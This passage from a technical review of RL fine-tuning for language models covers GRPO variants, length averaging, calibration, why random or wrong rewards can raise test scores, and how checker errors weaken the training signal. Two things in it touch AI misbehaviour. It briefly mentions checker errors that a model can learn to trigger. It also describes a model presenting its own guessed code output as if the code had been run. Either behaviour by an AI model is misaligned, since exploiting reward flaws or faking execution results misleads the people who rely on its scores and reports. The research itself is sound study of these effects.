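Weighting problems differently changes what training maximises. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) showed that with large groups GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt. The result assumes one update per batch of rollouts, so that clipping has no effect, and leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The derivation below also leaves out the division by length.

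Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a convenient starting point. As before, $\psi_i$ is the log-probability gradient of rollout $i$. Let $\bar\psi_+$ and $\bar\psi_-$ be its averages over the correct and wrong rollouts. Inserting the two advantages into GRPO's update for one prompt gives

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,\psi_i = \hat\sigma\,(\bar\psi_+ - \bar\psi_-), \qquad \hat\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

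The multiplier $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by $\hat\sigma$, so its multiplier is $\hat\sigma^2$. Under both rules, a group split evenly between successes and failures produces the largest update. For a group of eight with one success, the multiplier is 0.33 under GRPO, two-thirds of the maximum of 0.50, and 0.11 under Dr. GRPO, less than half of the maximum of 0.25.

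The next step is to find what the difference $\bar\psi_+ - \bar\psi_-$ is on average. The average of $\psi$ over correct responses is the gradient of $\log p$, which is $\nabla p/p$. Over wrong responses it is the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, which is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar\psi_+ - \bar\psi_-] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

In a large group, $\hat\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO's expected update is therefore

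$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)} = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

For Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is close to $p(1-p)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\nabla p$. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) confirms that this holds for groups of any size, apart from the constant factor $(G-1)/G$.

Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate, so a gain of ten percentage points counts the same on every problem. Under GRPO's objective, a gain from 0% to 10% or from 90% to 100% counts 3.2 times as much as a gain from 45% to 55%. Both objectives are highest when the policy always succeeds on every problem, but they can favour different policies when improving on one problem means getting worse at another.

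Some methods put even more weight on hard problems. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's update by the share of wrong answers in the group maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The only correct rollout in a group of eight then gets 4.6 times as much credit as a correct rollout in an evenly split group.

### Small groups limit the bias

The weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, but it applies only in the limit of large groups. When a policy rarely solves a problem, most groups contain no correct answer and have no effect on training, and nearly all the others contain exactly one. Averaging the exact update over the possible numbers of correct answers shows that the weight on $\nabla p$ can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the group size. In groups of eight, the weight is 1.86 for a problem the policy solves half the time and at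 most 2.65 for any problem, which is only 1.4 times as much. In groups of sixteen, the maximum rises to 3.9.

Bay and Yearick estimated how dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the update on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B attempted 64 times each. They called a problem extreme if the model solved it in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of attempts. In the large-group limit, the division raises extreme problems' share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

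The simulation had 6,000 artificial prompts, each with one adjustable number that set its success rate. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This gap may partly reflect step size. $\hat\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so it is at least twice $\hat\sigma^2$, and GRPO would take larger steps on every prompt at the same learning rate. The simulation also could not show whether the extra weight on hard problems rewards bad reasoning, because its prompts involved no reasoning.

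### Lucky answers on hard problems

The difficulty bias probably increases the credit that flawed positives receive, though this is inferred, not measured. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved, and these are the problems where each success gets the most credit. A lucky guess that is the only correct answer among eight gets a credit of +2.65.

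A rough calculation suggests that the effect is modest. It uses the earlier mix of problems before training, with 70% accuracy and a flawed share of 26% on easy problems, and 10% accuracy and a flawed share of 60% on hard ones.

| Credit for each correct answer | Share of positive credit that goes to flawed positives |
|---|---|
| The same for all | 30% |
| Reward minus the mean | 36% |
| Reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 39% |

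Subtracting the mean accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, and Dr. GRPO keeps that step. These figures assume large groups, and smaller groups would reduce the effect of the division. They also count only positive credit, not the penalties for failed guesses.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards distorts the credit by changing how much one problem counts relative to another. This matters when a guessing habit learned on one problem spreads to others. On a single prompt, the division can't move flawed reasoning ahead of sound reasoning, because it rescales every advantage in the group by the same factor.

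The extra credit also goes to sound solutions. If a policy finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts, that proof gets the same +2.65 as a lucky guess would, and the stronger reinforcement may keep it from disappearing. The effect on reasoning therefore depends on what share of the correct answers to hard problems come from sound reasoning rather than luck. To measure this effect, researchers could train the same model with and without the division and compare the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning at each level of difficulty.

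### Averaging over tokens

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) distinguishes three ways to handle length: dividing by each response's own length, dividing by the group's total length, and not dividing at all. *DAPO* (2025) divides by the group's total length, so each token in a group has the same weight regardless of its response's length. It still divides by the standard deviation.

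Weighting every token in a group equally removes the discount for long wrong answers, but it ties the balance between rewards and penalties to length. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this "sign-length coupling". Suppose half the answers in a group are correct and the wrong ones are on average four times as long. The wrong answers then contain 80% of the tokens and carry 80% of the weight. If GRPO instead averages within each response first, the correct and wrong answers each carry 50%.

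Their alternative, published in May 2026, averages over the tokens of the correct responses and of the wrong responses separately. It then combines the two averages according to the number of responses on each side:

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{correct}}\sum_t m_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\sum_t m_{i,t}.$$

Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the total numbers of tokens in the correct and wrong responses, and $m_{i,t}$ is GRPO's clipped term for each token. The next table shows each token's weight, in ten-thousandths, for a group of four responses with advantages of +1 and −1.

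| Response | Average within each response | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +5.0 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | +1.7 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

If the 500-token response is a lucky guess and the 1,500-token response is a full derivation, GRPO gives the guess three times as much credit per token. Token averaging and the balanced rule give both the same credit per token.

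Whether sign-length coupling is a bias depends on what it is compared with. The plain policy gradient also sums the terms for all tokens, so wrong answers contribute more to it when they are long. Huang and colleagues group Dr. GRPO with token averaging for this reason, even though Dr. GRPO is meant to be unbiased. Token averaging differs from the plain gradient mainly by giving less weight to prompts with long responses.

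The balanced rule, in contrast, partly restores the incentive to lengthen wrong answers. A longer wrong answer increases $N_-$, which lowers the penalty on each token of every wrong answer in the group. If there is only one wrong answer, the incentive is as strong as in GRPO.

### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

On a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the expected update for the prompt but not its direction. When outcomes are random and rewards are graded, the division can also reverse the direction. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as whether switching off a gene has a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the predicted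 probability matches the true one.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and that half of the rollouts predict 70% and the other half 90%. The 90% prediction gets a slightly higher reward when the event happens (−0.11 against −0.36), but a much lower one when it doesn't (−2.30 against −1.20). Its average advantage without the division is therefore about −0.08, so training favours the accurate prediction of 70%.

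Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a small win and a large loss. Both predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards were. The bolder prediction gets +1 70% of the time and −1 the other 30%, an average of $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so training favours it even though it is wrong. As predictions become more extreme, the penalty for being wrong varies more between rollouts, so the division shrinks that penalty further.

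Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with a very small model that learned a separate set of probabilities for each of 20 categories of question. With the division, its predictions went to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real gene experiments. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the event happened.

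| Training | Calibration error, simulated data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%. A developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the overconfidence. PPO with clipping stayed well calibrated, so clipping did not cause the overconfidence.

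### GSPO's weights for whole responses

Length also enters the calculation when developers reuse rollouts for several updates. GRPO then corrects for the change in the policy with a separate probability ratio for each token. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) uses a single ratio for the whole response. If $W$ is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and $T$ is its length in tokens, GSPO uses

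$$s = W^{1/T},$$

the geometric mean of the token ratios. The exponent keeps the weight of a long response from becoming extremely large or small.

Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) explain in *ReSPO* that GSPO's averaging over tokens makes the correction depend on length, crediting the point to the paper on an earlier method, VESPO. Suppose every token of two responses has become 0.02% more likely. A response of 1,000 tokens is then 1.2 times as likely as before, and one of 10,000 tokens is 7.4 times as likely. GSPO gives both a weight of 1.0002, so the longer a response is, the less its weight reflects how far the policy has moved.

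This problem disappears when each batch is used for only one update, because all the ratios are then 1. But GSPO's gradient also has a factor of $1/T$, which comes from differentiating the exponent. So even on the first update, each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one, as in GRPO.

Chen and colleagues propose ReSPO, which weights responses by a function of $W$ itself. In all six of their settings, it scored higher late in training than the methods with clipping. But ReSPO also treats correct and wrong responses differently, so the gain does not show how much harm the length dependence does.

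### How much the corrections change results

Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer and kept reasoning performance about the same, so the main benefit they claim is shorter output. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs scored 43.3% (13 of 30 problems) on the 2024 AIME, but that result also depended on their choice of base model, prompt format and training problems.

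Models that write shorter responses can also be more accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token averaging. Without a length penalty, it scored 19.5% on the 2024 AIME and used over 12,000 tokens per response. With their best penalty, it scored 24.7% and used about 6,600. On Qwen3-1.7B, though, training without a penalty did as well or slightly better. These results show that length matters, but because they concern an explicit length penalty, they don't show which way of averaging is best.

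Huang and colleagues compared the three ways of averaging on two models and two sets of training problems. The table gives the average accuracy over six benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model and training problems | Within each response | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
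| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule finished first in three of the four settings, but only once by more than 0.3 percentage points. When runs were compared at their best points, it led in two. Huang and colleagues call the improvement consistent, but differences this small are weak evidence for that, especially as the table doesn't show how much repeated runs varied. The clearest pattern is that token averaging finished behind the balanced rule in all four settings, by 0.3 to 3.4 points.

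A small study from October 2026 shows how large that spread can be. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps, changing the scaling rules one at a time. Hou ran each of the four variants twice, with different random seeds. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO. Its leads of 0.3 and 1.8 points are about as large as the differences between seeds.

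The choice of prompt mattered far more in Hou's experiments. Three worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3%, and without them almost every group would have contained only wrong answers. The length corrections also had little to correct, since responses averaged only about 100 to 140 tokens. Like Huang and colleagues, Hou compared the variants by scoring final answers and did not check whether the reasoning was sound.

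## Why can random or wrong rewards raise test scores?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether a higher score after training comes from what the model learned from the rewards, as researchers usually assume when they compare training methods by score. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

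| Reward | Responses that earn 1 instead of 0 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those with the most common answer among 64 samples from the original model | 27.1 |
| One example | Those with the correct answer, using a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong label | Those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
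| Random | Half of them, chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, while true rewards added 15.3. True rewards had a clear lead on the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model's training data was collected. The other rewards changed the 2025 score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo-2 models improved substantially only with true rewards, and Llama models' scores often stayed the same or fell with weaker rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, improved with most of the rewards, including those based on wrong labels.

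### Solutions written as code

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B that training might be strengthening. They found that the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), for example, it wrote a program followed by the line "output: 10.816653826391969", which was its own prediction presented as the result of running the program. It then gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

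Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% of the time without code. The paper's table gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%. Under the format and wrong-label rewards, the share of solutions with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. Under true rewards, the share also rose at first, but fell as the model got better at solving problems without code.

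If accuracy had not changed either with or without code, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the score by 10 points, to about 59.5%. That is roughly half the gain that random rewards produced.

To test whether code causes the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every solution with a statement that it would use Python. Its score rose to 64.4%, while the same statement lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B while withholding the reward from any response that contained the word "python". The format reward then no longer improved scores, but the wrong-label reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Code therefore explains part of the improvement, and other habits, such as repeating text less often, may explain some of the rest.

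### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

Format rewards don't check whether the answer is correct, and wrong-label rewards favor an incorrect one, but both depend on the response, so they can still steer training. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a response needs mostly correct reasoning to match them. A response also has to state a readable answer to match any label.

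Random rewards are independent of the response. In the notation of the earlier sections, the expected contribution of rollout $i$ to the plain policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\,\psi_i] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[\psi_i] = 0.$$

The expectation splits into two factors because the coin tosses are independent of the text. The average advantage is zero because the advantages in a group add up to zero and every rollout has the same chance of a reward. In the group of solutions to 16/64, striking out the sixes and dividing by 16 are each as likely to get positive credit as negative credit.

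Random rewards penalise correct responses as often as they reward them, on average, so the fact that a model is usually right does not by itself explain why they help. For example, if 12 of 16 responses are correct and a random half of the group gets a reward, then on average six of the eight rewarded responses are correct, and so are six of the eight penalised ones.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If the rewards are independent coin tosses and no training decision uses the answer checker, replacing the checker with any other, even one that accepts only wrong answers, doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs. Any improvement must therefore come from the model, the prompts, the training rule or chance.

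How often the model received random rewards hardly mattered. Shao and colleagues got gains of 15 to 20 points with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001. At 0.001, with 16 responses per prompt, only about one prompt in a batch of 64 affects the model. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected, because every advantage was zero.

A model can still change when the expected gradient is zero. Each update moves the parameters in a random direction, and over a run the parameters can drift far from where they started. The average score over many runs can change too, because accuracy is not a linear function of the parameters. Clipping also treats positive and negative credit differently.

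### Clipping as the source of direction

Clipping removes a token's contribution once its probability has moved too far in the direction that its advantage favours. With random rewards, the token's expected gradient becomes

$$\mu\,\nabla\rho \times \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon,\\ -1 & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

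where $\rho$ is the token's probability ratio from the clipped objective and $\mu$ is half the average size of the advantage. Suppose $\rho$ has risen above the upper limit. Positive advantages no longer have any effect, but negative ones still do, so on average the update pulls the token back down. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens.

This pull affects common and rare tokens differently. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping pushes a token that started at a probability of 0.85 back up if it falls below 0.68, but can never pull it down, because its probability would have to exceed 1.02. If a token started at 0.02, clipping pushes it up below 0.016 and pulls it down above 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that random drift therefore tends to strengthen what the model already does. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which happens to improve its accuracy. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes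 code in 98% of its responses, but its solutions with code are correct only 21% of the time, compared with 40% without.

They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted it from the training software. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch of rollouts produced only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1. Random rewards made code more common and raised accuracy by about 21 points with clipping, but produced no reliable improvement over 650 steps without it.

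The comparison has two weaknesses. The runs with one update per batch made an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift. And when the team deleted clipping from the software and repeated the training with different random seeds, some runs still reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues therefore call the clipping explanation a conjecture in the 2025 version of the paper. In the February 2026 revision, they present it as the explanation and add that such gains do not reflect real improvements in capability.

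### Clipping and entropy in repeated runs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on the same problems with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens in a typical update and never more than 0.2%.

They also calculate that, in their settings, the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping, and conclude that clipping cannot give training a meaningful direction.

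This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs. It compares absolute sizes, but under random rewards the unclipped signal points in random directions and averages to zero. The combined effect of random pushes grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while that of consistent pushes grows in proportion to the number of updates. A consistent push 17 times smaller than the random ones would therefore match their combined effect after about $17^2 = 289$ updates. Shao and colleagues' runs had 300 steps of eight updates each, or 2,400 updates in total.

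In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy, which measures how spread out the model's choices are, consistently fell with clipping and rose without it. Some runs improved with clipping and some without it, so a fall in entropy cannot be the general cause of the gains. Their theory predicts that unclipped random rewards can either raise or lower entropy. When a model chooses between two options, an update lowers entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and raises it otherwise.

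Becoming more certain should help a model that already favours correct solutions and harm one that favours wrong ones. Chen and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When they switched to harder training problems from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not improve meaningfully over 20 passes through the data, while two stronger models, QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, made early gains.

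They explain the advantage of stronger models by how much useful credit random rewards destroy. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_c$ correct ones, true rewards (before division by the standard deviation) would give the correct rollouts a total advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. The expected loss under random rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or only two are correct. But the loss always equals the full credit that true rewards would have given, so the expected remaining credit is zero for both strong and weak models. The formula can help explain why training is steadier at high accuracy, but not why accuracy rises.

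### Memorised test problems

Random rewards could also raise scores by making a model more likely to recall answers it saw in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models for memorization by giving them the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest of problem reproduced exactly | Llama3.1-8B: rest of problem reproduced exactly |
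|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained many of the older test problems, but it does not show that random rewards raise scores by making the model recall them.

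To test that, Wu and colleagues trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. Its results improved steadily when the reward reflected how close its answer was to the true value. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

Besides being new, the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with answers to many decimal places. Writing code may not help much with these, because the model cannot run it. If the gains on MATH-500 came from writing more code, they could also disappear on these problems. The result shows that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the MATH-500 gains came from recalled answers or from other habits that help on ordinary competition problems.

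Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in common test problems, so it must at least have learned a method that fits the new numbers rather than only recalling answers. However, it stopped using code when they rewrote the problems with a different story.

### Retrieval inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. As training with wrong-label rewards went on, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo models.

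Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the new correct answers. Copying from the feed-forward parts of the network, which researchers often describe as a store of facts, worked much better than copying from the attention parts. Copying worked well up to layer 20 and much less well from layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers raised or lowered performance on memorised problems.

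The experiments make retrieval plausible, but the choice of problems weakens the case. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model got right because it wrote more code or formatted its answer properly. The activations also restored answers well in earlier layers, so the case for singling out layers 18 to 20 depends partly on their separate analysis of the weights.

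Yan and colleagues accept that memorisation cannot explain all of the gains. Scores rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which the model had not memorised, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest that training helped the model present its solutions in the expected form.

### Recovery from a poor prompt

A base model can score badly because the prompt does not suit it, and training can then raise the score by adapting the model to the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the fixed text that marks the parts of a conversation, than without it. Most of the apparent gains from training restored roughly the accuracy the model had without the template.

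Even a meaningless prompt can raise a model's test score without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4% higher on MATH-500 with a prompt of typesetters' placeholder text than with the default prompt.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with worked examples in its prompt, which require no training. In Hou's experiments, worked examples greatly improved the untrained OLMo-2 model, so this baseline can matter a lot.

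### Questions made of random tokens

Mao and colleagues studied the effect of random rewards on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training. They tested the models on newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

One experiment used two versions of the same model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training. Mid-training is the next stage and uses more carefully selected data. Each version generated a set of rollouts, and each was then trained separately on each set, with identical random rewards. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination.

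| Version that wrote the rollouts | Version trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Accuracy of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more from the same text and rewards, so how much a model benefits also depends on what it has already learned. Chen and colleagues' account would suggest that the quality of the rollouts explains the benefit, but it cannot be the full explanation.

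The second experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition, the prompt still told the model to solve a maths problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. In the other condition, the whole prompt was random, and accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run.

When random tokens replaced the question, the model had no problem to solve and no memorised answer to retrieve. It could still practise responding to the instruction, for example by setting out steps and stating an answer in the right place. A general change in how the model responds is therefore a likely cause of the higher scores, though Mao and colleagues do not identify the exact mechanism and acknowledge that it could be superficial.

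The best runs overstate how much random rewards help. In a separate set of experiments, Mao and colleagues trained the early mid-training version eight times and got a mean gain of 26.8 points, but most of it came from four runs. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. This variation may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw little improvement in OLMo-2.

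### Which explanations can be true together

Some of these explanations concern what changes the model, and others concern why the change raises its score. One of each kind can be true at the same time, because clipping or random drift could make a model write more code, recall more answers or follow the format more reliably. Wu and colleagues, for example, use the clipping argument to explain why memorised answers, which already have high probabilities, become even more likely.

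Studies disagree on whether clipping is necessary. Shao and colleagues found no reliable gains without it, but Chen and colleagues found that unclipped runs often improved. Unclipped runs also occasionally succeeded in the first study, which suggests that clipping is not strictly necessary, although it may still make improvement more likely in some set-ups. Because runs vary so much, a fair test would need many seeds and the same number of updates with and without clipping.

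The studies also disagree about memorisation. Wu and colleagues call it the main cause and reject the explanation based on code. Chen and colleagues object that their distilled Llama model also gained from random rewards, rising from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before an unclipped run broke down. That example is not decisive, because they also report signs that both the model it was built from and the model whose outputs it was trained on had already been exposed to MATH-500. The OLMo-2 results on newly generated problems are better evidence that random rewards can raise scores without recalled answers. Memorisation could still account for much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500.

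None of these explanations shows why random drift should usually lead to improvement. The OLMo-2 results suggest that it often doesn't, and that large gains depend on the model having useful abilities that don't appear in its usual responses.

### Controls for claims about better reasoning

If random rewards can produce most of the rise in test scores after RLVR, the rise is weak evidence of better reasoning. This matters for many of the studies in the earlier sections, which trained Qwen2.5 models. Comparing two reward rules on the same model avoids part of the problem, because both runs start with the same memorized material and the same prompt. But one rule may only bring out an existing behavior faster, so a lead of a few points still needs checking.

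The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. The other experiments suggest further checks.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train the same model with random rewards and with format rewards | The gain does not depend on knowing which answers are correct |
| Give the original model its best prompt, with worked examples | Training only repaired a poor match between model and prompt |
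| Use test problems that are newer than the pretraining data | The model recalled answers |
| Ask the model to complete truncated test problems | The model had memorised the test |
| Train models from several families | The gain depends on a habit of one family |
| Repeat each run with different seeds and report the mean and spread | The gain came from a lucky run |

Some earlier results meet part of this standard. Wen and colleagues found the clearest increase in the share of solutions with sound reasoning on the 2025 AIME, which the base model could not have memorised. Comparing this with a random-reward run judged the same way would strengthen the result. If the share rose just as much in that run, rewards for correct answers could not be the reason.

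## How much error in the rewards can training survive?

Real rewards are usually more accurate than random ones but still contain errors. An answer checker may reject 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2, or accept a faulty program because its tests miss the bug, and some reference answers are wrong. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are a separate danger. When the model can't exploit the errors, their effect depends largely on how much more often the checker accepts right answers than wrong ones.

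### The signal that remains

Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability FPR (the false positive rate), and that nothing else about the response affects its verdict. The calculation in Wen and colleagues' theorem on sound reasoning then applies again, with right and wrong answers in place of sound and flawed chains. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the expected advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, are

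$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] = (1-p)\,J, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = -p\,J, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$, so errors simply multiply both advantages by $J$.

If the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, TPR is 0.6, FPR is 0.4 and $J$ is 0.2. The average update still favours correct answers, but it is only a fifth as strong as it would be without the reversals. At 50%, $J$ is zero and the reward no longer depends on whether the answer is correct, and above 50%, training favours wrong answers.

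The weaker signal is also harder to estimate. When 40% of rewards are flipped, the average signal on a question that the policy solves half the time is five times smaller, but individual rewards vary as much as before. Estimating the signal's direction with the same precision therefore takes about 25 times as many rollouts. On hard questions, GRPO weakens the signal further because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the policy is right 10% of the time, the flips raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.49, which leaves 12% of the original signal instead of 20%.

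Checker errors also shrink any advantage that sound reasoning gains from reaching the right answer more often. If sound chains reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed ones with probability $\beta$, their chances of a reward differ by $(\alpha-\beta)J$. In the earlier example, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.2, flipping 40% of the rewards shrinks the difference from 0.70 to 0.14. Random errors therefore slow the removal of flawed reasoning, but they don't favour it, because they don't change which chains are rewarded more often. A shortcut that succeeds more often than a full derivation is still rewarded more often, but by a smaller margin.

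Common checkers are well above the point where the signal vanishes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which makes $J$ about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which makes $J$ about 0.50.

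### Speed and endpoint

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. They treat each question as a choice between a few recurring ways of answering it. With one right way and one wrong way, the probability of a right answer changes over training time $t$ as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

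where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error-prone rewards. As long as $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, only $J$ can make the right side negative. Any positive $J$ therefore carries $p$ towards 1, and any negative $J$ carries it towards 0. Errors would then change the rate of learning but not its "fate", and a checker with $J = 0.5$ would need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

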